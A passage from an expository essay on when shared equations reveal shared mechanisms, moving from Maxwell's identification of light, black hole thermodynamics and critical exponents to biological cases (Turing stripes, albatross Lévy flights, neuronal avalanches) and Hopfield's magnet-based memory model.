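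Maxwell had reached this calculation by imagining wheels and vortices in a medium. He denied that they were "a mode of connection existing in Nature", and in 1865 he derived the speed of electromagnetic waves without them. Physicists later gave up the medium as well, but still identified light with those waves. Since the prediction needed neither the wheels nor the medium, its success couldn't show that either was real.

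Two things can share a constant without being the same thing. In 2017 astronomers detected gravitational waves and gamma rays from one collision of neutron stars, and the two arrived within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years. Gravitational waves therefore move at the speed of light, as nearly as anyone can tell, but they aren't light. Physicists now explain this speed as a property of space and time, and anything without mass travels at it. If Maxwell had known only that light and electromagnetic waves have the same speed, he would have had good evidence that they were connected, but not that light is electromagnetic.

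Maxwell also had other evidence linking light to electromagnetism. Longair describes how Michael Faraday had sent polarised light through glass in a strong magnetic field and found that the field rotated the direction of polarisation. Polarised light vibrates in a fixed direction at right angles to its path, and the waves in Maxwell's equations also vibrate at right angles to theirs. His theory also connected how much a material bends light with how it responds to an electric field. For most transparent materials, the square of the refractive index should equal the permittivity, a measure of that response. Both are about 1.0006 for air. For water, however, the square of the index is about 1.8 and the permittivity in a steady field is about 80, because water molecules turn to follow a steady field but can't keep up with the rapidly changing field of light. The two numbers agree when one measures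 the permittivity at the frequency of light. Maxwell acknowledged in 1865 that his theory was still imperfect for rapid vibrations.

The 1865 paper also contains an attempted identification that failed. Gravity follows the same inverse-square law as magnetism, and the lines of force near two heavy bodies have the same shape as those near two like magnetic poles. Maxwell therefore asked whether gravity also works through the medium. But masses attract, whereas like poles repel, and this change of sign means that the medium must have less energy wherever there is a gravitational force. To keep the energy from becoming negative anywhere, *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* has to give undisturbed space an enormous energy. Maxwell could not understand how a medium could have such a property, so he went no further.

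In 1888, Heinrich Hertz became the first person to make and detect electromagnetic waves in order to compare them with light. He made sparks jump between two metal spheres and watched for small sparks in the gap of a separate detector. A reflecting sheet produced standing waves, from which he measured the wavelength. He calculated the frequency from the inductance and capacitance of his apparatus, using the formula for the circuit in the first section (without resistance). A wavelength of 30 centimetres and a frequency of a billion cycles per second give a speed of 300,000,000 metres per second. Longair calls the agreement with light almost exact. A history on the website Superphysics gives only "of the same order", which is the safer wording, since Hertz calculated the frequency instead of measuring it.

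The other tests mattered more than the speed. Hertz showed that his waves travel in straight lines, reflect and can be polarised, and he bent them with a prism of pitch that weighed about 600 kilograms. Mulligan (1989), in *Heinrich Hertz and the Development of Physics*, also lists diffraction and interference. Hertz's waves were some 600,000 times longer than those of visible light, but physicists could now make them with purely electrical equipment and show that they behaved like light in test after test. In 1865 Maxwell had inferred a shared nature from the match in speed and a few known connections between light and electromagnetism. After 1888, anyone who denied it had to explain why two different kinds of wave behaved alike in all these tests despite their different wavelengths.

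### Do black holes have a temperature?

A black hole is a region that not even light can leave, and its boundary is the horizon. In 1973 James Bardeen, Brandon Carter and Stephen Hawking published *The Four Laws of Black Hole Mechanics*. For a black hole that does not rotate and has no charge, their first law is

dM = (κ/8πG) dA,

in units where the speed of light is 1. Here M is the mass, A is the area of the horizon, G is Newton's gravitational constant, and κ is the surface gravity, which measures the strength of gravity at the horizon. The first law of thermodynamics, for a body that does no work, is

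dE = T dS,

where E is energy, T temperature and S entropy. Mass is a form of energy, so the left sides match, and the resemblance continues in the other laws:

| Black hole | Ordinary body |
|---|---|
| surface gravity is the same all over a settled horizon | temperature is the same throughout a body in equilibrium |
| the area of the horizon never decreases | the entropy of an isolated body never decreases |

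Bardeen, Carter and Hawking nevertheless denied that surface gravity was a temperature or that area was an entropy. They wrote that the effective temperature of a black hole is absolute zero. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) explains that a black hole in general relativity absorbs everything and emits nothing. In a warm box, it would take in heat forever without giving any back, so it can never be in equilibrium with anything warmer than absolute zero. Jacob Bekenstein had already suggested taking the analogy seriously, but most physicists regarded it as a formal curiosity.

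Hawking changed their minds with a calculation in 1974 and 1975. When he applied quantum theory to the space around a black hole, he found that it should emit radiation like a warm body, at a temperature

T = ħκ/2π,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and the units make the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant 1. The analogy alone had left this number open. We could double the temperature and halve the entropy, and T dS would still equal (κ/8πG) dA. Hawking's result fixes the temperature, and the first law then makes the entropy A/4Għ.

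As with light, a calculation outside the analogy supplied the missing constant, but for black holes no measurement exists to check it against. A black hole of the Sun's mass has a temperature T of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The microwave radiation that fills the universe is more than 40 million times hotter and would swamp the black hole's own radiation.

In 2016 John Dougherty and Craig Callender argued, in *Black Hole Thermodynamics*, that the analogy is much weaker than physicists think. In their view, it compares black holes with a caricature of thermodynamics. For example, under the ordinary law about equal temperatures, two bodies that are each in equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other. The corresponding black hole law covers only different places on one horizon. They also objected that a main argument for giving black holes an entropy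 relies on the controversial idea that entropy is a lack of information.

David Wallace replied in 2018, in the first part of *The case for black hole thermodynamics*, that black holes are thermodynamic systems in the fullest sense. Hawking radiation is central to his reply because it lets black holes exchange heat with each other and with ordinary matter. One can then ask which of two black holes is hotter and whether they are in equilibrium, which answers the complaint about a single horizon.

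I think Wallace is right that black holes are thermodynamic systems if they radiate. A gas and a magnet can have the same temperature although their parts are quite different, because temperature determines which way heat flows between bodies in contact. "Thermodynamic system" is therefore a functional kind, and a black hole belongs to it only if it can exchange heat. So "The Four Laws of Black Hole Mechanics" (1973) was right, given what was known then, to deny that black holes have a temperature, even though each of its laws had a thermodynamic counterpart. Crowther and colleagues think physicists have accepted the temperature as real too soon, because no one has observed radiation from a black hole.

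### Why boiling fluids resemble magnets

In critical phenomena, scientists do have both a precise match and a proof of what it means. If we heat water under enough pressure to keep some of it liquid, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser. At 374 °C the two densities meet and the boundary between liquid and vapour disappears. This is the critical point. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference between the densities is proportional to

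(T_c − T)^β, with β about 0.33.

In 1945 Edward Guggenheim showed that the liquid and vapour densities of eight fluids, including neon, oxygen and methane, follow almost the same curve once one divides each temperature and density by its value at the critical point. Near that point, the difference between the two densities shrinks by a factor of about 2.1 each time the temperature gets ten times closer to its critical value. The magnetisation of certain magnets shrinks by the same factor, within measurement error, as they are heated towards their own critical temperature. In these magnets, the magnetism of each atom can point only in one of two opposite directions.

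Older theories, in which each atom responds only to the average of the others, also predicted a single exponent for fluids and magnets, but they gave the wrong value, ½. They failed because patches of all sizes form near the critical point, dense and thin in a fluid or magnetised up and down in a magnet, and an average ignores them. Kenneth Wilson developed the method that succeeded, *renormalisation*, in the early 1970s.

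1. Divide the material into small cells and record whether each one is up or down, or dense or thin.
2. Group the cells into blocks two cells wide, and give each block a single value, such as that of the majority.
3. Work out how strongly the blocks must influence each other to produce the same large-scale pattern, and treat the blocks as new cells.
4. Repeat.

Each round doubles the size of the cells and changes the numbers in the description. For these fluids and magnets, a round multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by about 3.0 and the suitably scaled magnetisation (or density difference) by about 1.43. A magnet three times as far below its critical temperature therefore has a magnetisation 1.43 times as large. Since 3^0.326 is 1.43, the exponent must be about 0.326.

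Meanwhile the effects of other details, such as the arrangement of the atoms or the exact shape of the force between them, shrink. Even the effect that shrinks most slowly keeps only about 56% of its size in each round, which leaves about 0.3% after ten rounds. The materials have to be close to the critical point because further away, the temperature difference becomes large before these effects fade.

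Three features still matter after many rounds: the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point, and whether the forces are short-range. The exponent is about 0.37 if each atom's magnetism can point in any direction, and ⅛ in a flat layer where it can point in only two. So an exponent of 0.33 is evidence about symmetry and dimension, but not about what the material is made of. It doesn't even determine the critical temperature, which is 374 °C for water and 17 °C for xenon.

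The match is stronger evidence than a resemblance between curves, because a calculation explains why such different materials must agree. But it is evidence of a shared mechanism only for the large patches near the critical point. The forces that align atoms in a magnet are nothing like those that hold a liquid together.

Physicists often calculate the exponent with the Ising model, a very simple model that is nothing like a real fluid. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that the explanation of the fluid's behaviour comes from renormalisation, which shows that the differences between the model and the fluid don't matter. They deny that the model explains this behaviour by having certain features in common with the fluid. Listing dimension and symmetry as common features would not explain why these features matter and the others don't.

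Marc Lange replied in 2015 that being in the same group under renormalisation is itself a common feature, so their account may turn out to be the same as the one they reject. He also objected that the relation is symmetric, so if the model explains the fluid because the differences between them are irrelevant, the fluid should explain the model equally well, which nobody thinks it does.

Lange seems right that the fluid and the magnet have something in common. But Batterman and Rice are right about how we find out what it is, because one could inspect both systems for years without seeing a shared symmetry. Up and down are exact mirror images in the magnet, but liquid and vapour are nearly so only close to the critical point, where renormalisation shows that the difference between them fades.

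### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists have hoped to use a similar argument to learn about black holes from fluids. In 1981 William Unruh pointed out that a moving fluid can have a horizon for sound. If water running down a drain speeds up until it moves faster than sound travels through it, sound made below that point can't get back up. Near the horizon, sound obeys an equation of the same form as the one for light near a black hole, so Hawking's calculation that black holes emit radiation can be repeated for sound. Crowther and colleagues report that experiments with water tanks found a related effect, but only when researchers sent waves in. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported that the sound version of the radiation arose by itself in a gas of extremely cold atoms, as it would have to around a black hole.

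Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017, in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, that if we accept Steinhauer's result, it can be evidence that black holes radiate. Their argument assumes that one model describes the fluid well enough, another describes the black hole well enough, and the two models have the same structure under the relevant conditions. If the fluid then shows the predicted radiation, we can conclude that the black hole will too.

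Crowther and colleagues object that this argument begs the question. It assumes that the model of the black hole is adequate, which is true only if quantum theory works near a horizon as Hawking assumed. One reason to doubt this is that the radiation, traced back in time, comes from waves so close to the horizon that their wavelengths were far below 10⁻³⁵ metres, where nobody knows the laws of physics. Hawking's result holds only if those unknown laws don't affect it. Crowther and colleagues think that a discovery of the radiation should support this assumption, but an argument that already relies on the assumption can't support it.

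An experimenter who studies whirlpools in water can draw conclusions about air, smoke or liquid helium. These fluids count as the same kind of thing for this purpose because the same equation describes their flow. People can check the equation in smoke, but nobody can check it near the horizon of a black hole. The objection to drawing conclusions about black holes from fluids rests on this missing check, not on their being different kinds of thing.

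The defenders rely on universality here, as in the case of critical points. A fluid has its own short-wavelength problem, because the usual equation for sound fails when the waves are as short as the distance between atoms. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold calculated that the radiation survives a wide range of changes to the behaviour of very short waves. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) treats their work as an argument that the effect is both robust, surviving such changes within one type of system, and universal, appearing in different types. If so, an experiment with a fluid tests an assumption that also matters for black holes.

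In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, together with Stephan Hartmann, used Bayes' rule to work out how far such a test could raise the probability of Hawking radiation. They found that, on plausible starting probabilities, even a very large number of different experiments would not be conclusive, because each further success raises the probability by less. Their calculation shows that the argument is consistent, but not that its assumption about universality is true.

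Sean Gryb, Patricia Palacios and Thébault examined that assumption in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (2021) and found the arguments for it weaker than those for critical points. Renormalisation explains in one calculation why details within each material don't matter and why different materials have the same exponents. No existing argument explains both together for Hawking radiation. Nor has anyone measured Hawking radiation from a black hole, whereas physicists have measured the exponents of both fluids and magnets.

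Crowther and colleagues go too far, though, in saying that the experiments can neither confirm nor disconfirm anything about black holes. If the radiation had appeared in none of the fluids, and physicists had traced its absence to the behaviour of very short waves, they would surely have become less confident in Hawking's calculation, which assumes the same problem is unimportant. The opposite result should therefore raise their confidence, at least a little. How much depends on whether the unknown physics near a real horizon falls within the range that Unruh and Schützhold considered, which no experiment on a fluid can determine.

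## How did borrowed equations mislead biologists?

Fluids and magnets share an exponent near their critical points, and renormalisation explains why they must. Biologists who borrowed equations from chemistry and physics seldom had such an explanation. They usually had only a pattern that the equations reproduced, such as a row of stripes or a straight line on a graph. In the three cases below, a good fit persuaded many scientists of a claim that later tests overturned or left in doubt. All three ideas still have defenders, who are right on some points.

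### Turing's two chemicals

In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), Turing asked how an embryo that starts out nearly uniform can develop a pattern. He took his equations from physical chemistry. Substances react at rates that depend on their concentrations, and they diffuse from higher to lower concentration, much as heat flows from hot to cold. Diffusion alone evens out concentrations, but Turing showed that it can create a pattern when two reacting substances diffuse at different speeds.

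His simplest example has two neighbouring cells, each containing two substances, X and Y. The reactions produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1. X speeds up the production of both substances and Y slows both down, so biologists now call X the activator and Y the inhibitor. If every concentration is 1, both rates are zero and nothing changes.

Suppose a disturbance raises X to 1.06 and Y to 1.02 in the first cell, and lowers them to 0.94 and 0.98 in the second. If nothing can pass between the cells, the disturbance grows briefly and then dies away. Turing let both substances diffuse between the cells, Y nine times as easily as X. In the first cell, the reactions then add X at a rate of 0.18 and Y at 0.22, while diffusion removes X at 0.06 and Y at 0.18. The net gain is 0.12 for X but only 0.04 for Y. Most of the extra inhibitor, Y, leaks into the second cell, where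 it reduces the activator, X, even further. The difference between the cells grows as e^(2t), so it doubles every 0.35 units of time. If X and Y diffused equally fast, the difference would die away.

In a larger tissue, the activator builds up in some places by chance. The inhibitor spreads out from each of these peaks and prevents others from forming nearby. This produces spots or stripes whose spacing depends on the rates of reaction and diffusion. As Ball (2015) recounts in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, Hans Meinhardt and Alfred Gierer arrived at the same scheme in 1972 without knowing of Turing's paper.

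Turing called his model an idealisation "and consequently a falsification", and he chose the numbers in his two-cell example to keep the mathematics simple. He hoped the model kept the features that mattered most. Biologists would have to determine whether a real embryo had those features.

### The stripes of the fruit fly

A fruit fly embryo is about half a millimetre long. A few hours after the egg is laid, the gene *even-skipped* becomes active in seven stripes across it, about 0.04 millimetres apart. These stripes, and similar ones formed by other genes, prepare the division of the body into segments. In 1978 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that a Turing mechanism divides up the embryo, and Meinhardt built models of the process partly on the same ideas. According to Pacific Standard's *Eye on the Fly*, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, who led the search for the genes involved,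 expected to find such a mechanism.

The stripes looked like strong evidence for it because they were regular and appeared almost at the same time. Lacalli (2022), in *Patterning, From Conifers to Consciousness*, admits to having been one of the modellers who read them that way.

The test came from studying the DNA that controls the gene. In 1989, Goto, MacDonald and Maniatis reported in *Early and late periodic patterns of even skipped expression* that different stretches of DNA set up different stripes. In *Regulation of even-skipped stripe 2 in the Drosophila embryo* (1992), Small, Blair and Levine attached pieces of the control region to a marker gene and put them into flies. A piece only 480 letters long was enough to activate the marker gene in one stripe, within the limits of the normal stripe 2, and the stripe depended on that piece. Such a piece of DNA is called an *enhancer*.

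Four proteins bind to this enhancer. Bicoid and Hunchback switch the gene on, Giant helps set the stripe's front edge, and Krüppel helps set its back edge. These proteins are already unevenly distributed along the embryo, so the enhancer responds to a combination of concentrations that occurs in only one place.

A Turing mechanism can't work like this. In Turing's model the same reactions take place everywhere, and the stripes are repeated crests of one chemical wave. A piece of DNA that responded to the crests would produce all seven stripes, because nothing in the chemistry distinguishes the second crest from the fifth. For the same reason, a mutation that changed the reactions should disturb the whole pattern, but biologists found mutations that affected a single stripe.

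Enhancers and stripes do not match exactly one to one. *Regulation of two pair-rule stripes by a single enhancer* (1996) describes a stretch of DNA that produces both the third and the seventh stripe. *Unified bursting strategies in ectopic and endogenous even-skipped expression patterns* reports that embryos without the stripe 1 enhancer still had a dim stripe 1. But neither finding supports the wave explanation, since even when one enhancer produces two stripes, the other five depend on different DNA.

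Akam (1989) titled a commentary on these discoveries *Making stripes inelegantly*, and the title became a common description of them. Turing's equations fit on one line, whereas the fly needs many proteins and binding sites to produce a similar pattern. Akam recalls Nüsslein-Volhard saying that Meinhardt's models had misled the fly biologists for years.

Meinhardt thought this unfair. In *Hierarchical linkage of pattern-forming reactions to obtain a precise number of segments*, he points out that his models of 1985 and 1986 had several levels, in which a coarse pattern guides the formation of a finer one. He had proposed that the borders between coarse regions organise the finer stripes. If so, destroying the gene for one region should remove both of its borders, and with them about twice as many segments as the region covers. This happens with the gene Krüppel, which is active across about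 3.5 future segments, while embryos without it lack at least seven. He had also correctly predicted that at least two proteins from the coarse pattern would help activate each stripe.

The part of Meinhardt's model closest to Turing's failed. Meinhardt had expected the coarse pattern to fix only a few stripes, after which the rest would organise themselves, but it specifies the stripes in great detail. In his model, missing segments would also gradually form again, and in real mutants they don't. He agreed that a simple Turing mechanism could not be responsible, because it would never give exactly 14 stripes in only part of the embryo. The fixed spacing of Turing's stripes is a drawback here, because a region filled by seven stripes has room for an eighth if it grows by a seventh.

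Some doubt remains about how the fly evolved this way. Akam now thinks that fly biologists were "unfairly negative about modeling" and that an older repetitive process probably made insect segments before evolution added the detailed controls. According to Lacalli, many other insects and their relatives still form segments one after another through a self-organising process, though it relies on molecular clocks and moving wavefronts. James Sharpe, who studies limb development, suspects that Turing's mechanism may play some part even in the fly. But the evidence that it does not place the seven stripes is very strong.

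### Where Turing was right

The findings in the fly led many biologists to doubt that Turing's mechanism shaped any part of an animal. Like the modellers, they had generalised too quickly.

Angelfish provided the first good counterexample. In *A reaction-diffusion wave on the skin of the marine angelfish Pomacanthus*, Kondo and Asai (1995) found that the fish add stripes as they grow, whereas a zebra's stripes only widen. A young *Pomacanthus semicirculatus* has three stripes, which move apart until the fish is about 4 centimetres long. New stripes then appear between them and restore the original spacing. This happens again at 8 or 9 centimetres, as it should if a pattern with a fixed spacing forms on a growing surface.

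A related species, *Pomacanthus imperator*, has stripes that fork. As the fish grows, a fork can travel along the body like the slider of a zip, leaving an extra stripe behind it. Elsewhere, a stripe detaches from one neighbour and joins another. Kondo and Asai reproduced both changes in a simulation, including the intermediate stages, with the same equations and constants. They matched simulation steps to real time using one change that took 90 days in the fish and 50,000 steps in the simulation, or about 155 seconds per step. On that scale, a switch of stripes that took 5,000 steps should take 9 days. It took about 12 in the fish they photographed.

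A timing error of a quarter is large by Maxwell's standards. Still, the comparison tests much more than the look of the stripes, since there would be no reason to expect a pattern with a separate control for each stripe to rearrange in this way. Kondo and Asai called growth a "natural experiment". They had not altered the fish, and they did not know which molecules were involved.

Later work on zebrafish showed why that gap mattered. Kondo, Watanabe and Miyazawa (2021), in *Studies of Turing pattern formation in zebrafish skin*, report that the pigment cells do activate at short range and inhibit at long range, as the theory requires. But many of the individual reactions are unexpected under the classical model. Ball explains that the cells act on each other through direct contact and that the pattern doesn't depend on diffusing chemicals. The same-mechanism claim is therefore true of the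 zebrafish only if the "parts" are activation and inhibition rather than two diffusing substances.

Experimental interventions support a Turing model of how mammals' fingers and toes form. In *Digit patterning is controlled by a Bmp-Sox9-Wnt Turing network modulated by morphogen gradients*, Raspopovic and colleagues (2014) studied the buds from which mouse limbs grow. The gene *Sox9* is active where a digit will form, and the signalling proteins Bmp and Wnt are active in the gaps. Bmp promotes *Sox9*, Wnt suppresses it, and *Sox9* in turn reduces both. Drugs that block Bmp or Wnt changed the pattern of digits as the model had predicted. Genetic changes also alter the number of digits, as expected of a pattern with its own spacing when that spacing or the available room changes. Mice without the gene *Gli3* have a broad fan of extra digits, and they have even more if certain *Hox* genes are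 also missing.

Even in the digits, gradients across the limb adjust the Turing pattern. So the fly biologists were right that gradients matter, but they wrongly assumed that an embryo must use either gradients or self-organisation.

### The albatrosses that were sitting down

The second borrowed equation came from physics. A *Lévy flight*, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy, is a random walk in which the probability of a step of length l is proportional to l^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 3. Most steps are short, but a few are very long. Physicists used such walks to describe particles that spread faster than in ordinary diffusion.

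In *Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses* (1996), Viswanathan and colleagues applied the idea to seabirds. Devices on the birds' legs recorded when they were wet, which meant the birds were sitting on the sea, and the researchers counted each dry period as a flight. They plotted the frequency of flights against their duration on logarithmic axes, and the points lay close to a straight line with μ about 2.

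In 1999 Viswanathan and colleagues showed mathematically that a value near 2 is best for an animal that searches at random for scarce food and can return to places where it has found some. Natural selection seemed to have produced the optimal search pattern. Similar reports soon followed for other animals, including deer and bumblebees.

The conclusion depended on very few flights. Suppose that flights last at least one hour and that μ is exactly 2. One flight in ten then lasts more than 10 hours, and one in a hundred lasts more than 100. If the durations instead fall off exponentially, at a rate that still puts one flight in ten above 10 hours, only about one in a hundred billion lasts more than 100. In a record of 400 flights, we would expect four of these very long ones under the power law and none under the exponential, so a handful of errors in the record could determine which distribution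 appears to fit.

In *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer* (2007), Edwards and colleagues re-examined the original albatross records with additional information about the birds. The longest "flights" had come at the beginning and end of the trips, when the birds were sitting on their nests. A nest is dry, so the device recorded the same thing as it would in the air. Viswanathan and several of the other original researchers co-wrote the correction.

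Edwards and colleagues also analysed new albatross data with a finer time resolution. The frequency of long flights fell exponentially with their length, with no sign of a power law. The team then reanalysed the deer and bumblebee data by calculating how probable the data were under a power law and under other models, instead of drawing a straight line through a graph. None of the four data sets supported a Lévy flight.

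In *Foraging success of biological Lévy flights recorded in situ*, Humphries and colleagues (2012) defended the view that albatrosses sometimes move in Lévy patterns. They tracked wandering and black-browed albatrosses by satellite and recorded when the birds caught prey. Some stretches of movement fitted a power law with an upper limit, while others fitted ordinary random motion. While moving in the Lévy pattern, wandering albatrosses caught nearly four times as much food as they needed each day. Humphries and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier data and rejected the claim that albatrosses never show such patterns.

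This restores a modest same-behaviour claim for some birds some of the time, but it doesn't show that they search by a Lévy rule. Simon Benhamou had argued in *How many animals really do the Lévy walk?* (2007) that an animal can produce much the same record by switching between ordinary kinds of movement. Suppose 90% of moves last an hour on average, 9% last ten hours and 1% last a hundred, with exponential variation around each average. The share of moves longer than 1, 10 and 100 hours is then 42%, 4.2% and 0.37%. This is very close to the tenfold drop at each stage that a power law with μ = 2 requires, though the animal is only searching within patches of food, moving between them and sometimes leaving the area. The layout of the patches may even explain the whole pattern, if the animal just goes where the food is.

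To test whether an animal generates the pattern itself, researchers have to remove the information that might be guiding it. Sims and colleagues did this with fruit fly larvae in *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion* (2019). They blocked the nerve signals in the larvae's brains and sense organs and let them crawl. The paths still resembled Lévy walks with an upper limit, and the exponents averaged 1.96. This is the defenders' best evidence, and it makes an internal source for such movements plausible, at least in larvae, but an albatross that can smell and see its food may move differently.

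### Avalanches in the cortex

In *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (2003), John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz placed slices of rat cortex on a grid of 60 electrodes. They noted each sharp drop in voltage and divided the recording into intervals of about 4 milliseconds, roughly the time activity took to get from one electrode to the next. They called a run of active intervals between two silent ones an *avalanche*. Most avalanches involved only one or two electrodes, but some covered most of the grid. The probability of an avalanche of size s fell roughly as s^(−1.5).

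The equation behind this number describes a *branching process*. Mathematicians first used it in the nineteenth century to work out how family names die out, and physicists later applied it to nuclear chain reactions. In a simple version for the brain, each active neuron either activates two others or activates none, with equal probability. On average, then, it activates exactly one. The probabilities of avalanches with 1, 3, 5 and 7 neurons are

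1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 5/128,

and for large avalanches they fall as s^(−1.5). If the chance of activating two others drops from 0.5 to 0.4, avalanches of about 200 neurons become some 50 times rarer. If it rises above 0.5, some avalanches never end. The power law appears only at the boundary between activity that soon dies out and activity that can grow without limit, which is the critical point of this model.

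Beggs and Plenz estimated that one active electrode was indeed followed by about one other, and concluded that the cortex operates near a critical point. Their simulations suggested that a network passes on the most information there. As with the albatrosses, the measured exponent matched the exponent that was optimal under a theory.

But a simple noisy signal can produce the same numbers without any neuron activating another. If a signal moves up or down by one unit at each step with equal probability, then each time it rises above its starting level, the probabilities that it first returns after 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps are 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 5/128. The whole distribution exactly matches that of the branching process. Real noise tends to drift back towards its average, which cuts off the longest excursions, but it can still produce a similar distribution over a limited range.

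Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed that this danger is real for brain recordings. In *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?* (2010), they found near power laws in recordings from the cortex, but the result changed with the threshold for counting an event. Artificial random signals gave similar graphs. Neither the recordings nor the random signals passed a strict statistical test for power laws, but data from a simulated network that really was critical did.

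Better statistics alone could not have solved the problem, because bad fits were only part of it. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2017), Touboul and Destexhe simulated networks that were active but far from any critical point, and these also produced power laws. The power laws remained when they replaced the neurons with random units that did not interact.

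Defenders of criticality had meanwhile added a more demanding test, which uses three exponents. Let the probability of an avalanche of size s fall as s^(−τ) and the probability of one of duration T fall as T^(−α), and let the average size of an avalanche grow with its duration as T^γ. At a critical point, theory requires

γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

With Beggs and Plenz's values of 1.5 for τ and 2 for α, γ should be 2. Three separately measured numbers seem unlikely to fit together like this by chance.

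Any system with two power laws and a tight link between size and duration will pass this test, whether it is critical or not. The share of avalanches longer than T falls as T^(−(α−1)), and the share larger than s falls as s^(−(τ−1)). If duration more or less determines size, so that s is close to T^γ, the avalanches longer than T are also the ones larger than s. The two shares must then be equal, which gives the relation above, γ(τ − 1) = α − 1. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (2021), Destexhe and Touboul reported two non-critical systems that passed all the tests a recent study had used to find criticality in the brain.

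The brain may also be close to a critical point without being at one. Electrodes record only a tiny fraction of the neurons, which distorts estimates of how many others each neuron activates on average. Wilting and Priesemann corrected for this in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2018) and found averages of about 0.98 in the cortex of living animals. At 0.98, one extra spike leads to about 50 in total before the activity dies out, and at exactly 1 the average total would have no limit. The difference between 0.98 and 1 might be unimportant for a neuron, but anyone who claims that the brain is at a critical point has to specify how close to 1 the value must be.

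The better evidence for criticality comes from experiments that disturb the network. Shew and colleagues used drugs to weaken either excitation or inhibition in slices of cortex (*Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality*, 2009). The slices responded to the widest range of stimulus strengths when their avalanches were closest to the critical pattern. Ma and colleagues deprived rats of sight in one eye (*Cortical Circuit Dynamics Are Homeostatically Tuned to Criticality In Vivo*, 2019). The avalanches in the visual cortex moved away from the critical pattern, then returned to it over about two days. A chance resemblance to the critical pattern would not explain this recovery. But the brain may be regulating something else, such as the balance of excitation and inhibition, and the avalanches may change only as a result.

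In *Is criticality a unified setpoint of brain function?* (2025), Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew argued that healthy brains in general adjust themselves towards criticality. They pooled 140 data sets published between 2003 and 2024 and concluded that the long disagreement over the results came from a choice of method that had no bearing on what the brain was doing. If they are right about the method, the exponents from different laboratories no longer conflict, which removes one reason for doubt. But consistent exponents don't answer Touboul and Destexhe's objection. In *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2024), Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg found that neurons which merely respond to the same few slowly changing influences produce critical-looking avalanches over a wide range of settings. Shared influences such as arousal and movement are common in brains, so this alternative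 would also predict similar exponents almost everywhere.

Shew's group has since used a measure that borrows more of the physics. In *Cortex deviates from criticality during action and deep sleep*, Sooter and colleagues (2024) apply a form of renormalisation to the timing of brain activity and calculate how far it is from the nearest critical point. A distance that changes with behaviour is more informative than a label of "critical" or "not critical". The measure will be more convincing once it has been shown to rule out the non-critical systems that passed the earlier tests.

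The three cases involved different mistakes, which different checks could have caught. The fly's stripes are regular, but modellers attributed them to the wrong mechanism, as experiments on the fly's DNA later showed. The albatross curve rested on bad data, which someone could have discovered by checking where the birds were during their longest flights. Neuronal avalanches are real, but systems that are not critical can produce the same exponents. Researchers could learn this by running the same analysis on a system already known not to be critical.

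## What did the theory of memory take from the theory of magnets?

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a model of memory whose central equation physicists already used for magnets. He wanted to know whether many simple neurons, just by interacting, could recall a whole memory from a part of it, whereas the biologists in the previous section started with a pattern in the data and looked for an equation to fit it. Researchers have since used the same equation to summarise recordings of real neurons, and a descendant of it describes one step inside language models, though the symbols stand for different things in each case.

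### Magnets with two resting states, and with many

In the Ising model, which Ernst Ising studied in 1925, every atom i in a magnet has a "spin" s_i of either +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy of the magnet is

E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j,

where J_ij is the strength of the coupling between atoms i and j. The sum counts every pair twice, hence the ½. In Ising's version J_ij is the same positive number for all neighbours and zero for all other pairs, so neighbours have less energy when they point the same way. Two states have the lowest energy, all up and all down. At a temperature T, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A hot magnet is nearly always disordered, because the disordered states are so much more numerous.

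In a *spin glass*, some pairs of atoms favour the same direction and others favour opposite directions. For example, three atoms might have J = 1 between the first and second and between the second and third, but J = −1 between the first and third. No arrangement satisfies all three couplings. Six of the eight possible states satisfy two of them and share the lowest energy, −1. If all three couplings were +1, only two states would share the lowest energy.

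In 1978, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick published a model of spin glasses that has the same energy formula as Ising's model but couples every atom to every other with random strengths. If we imagine the energy as the height of a landscape, Ising's magnet has two deep valleys and the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has a huge number of them.

### Four neurons that remember

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) let each unit stand for a neuron that is either firing or silent, and each J_ij for the strength of the connection between two neurons. He used 1 and 0 for the two states, but +1 and −1 make the match with magnets easier to see. Each valley in the energy landscape is a stored memory, and the network recalls it by moving downhill from a partial or damaged version.

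Suppose that four units have to store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). Set each J_ij to the product of the pattern's values at i and j, divided by 4. The coupling between the first two units is then ¼, and the one between the first and third is −¼. Now flip the second unit, which gives (1, −1, −1, −1). Each unit's input is the sum of the other units' values, each multiplied by its coupling. For the second unit this is

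¼ × 1 + (−¼) × (−1) + (−¼) × (−1) = ¾.

A unit becomes +1 if its input is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the second unit flips back. The other three units already match the signs of their inputs, so they stay the same. The energy falls from 0 to −1.5, and the network has recalled the pattern.

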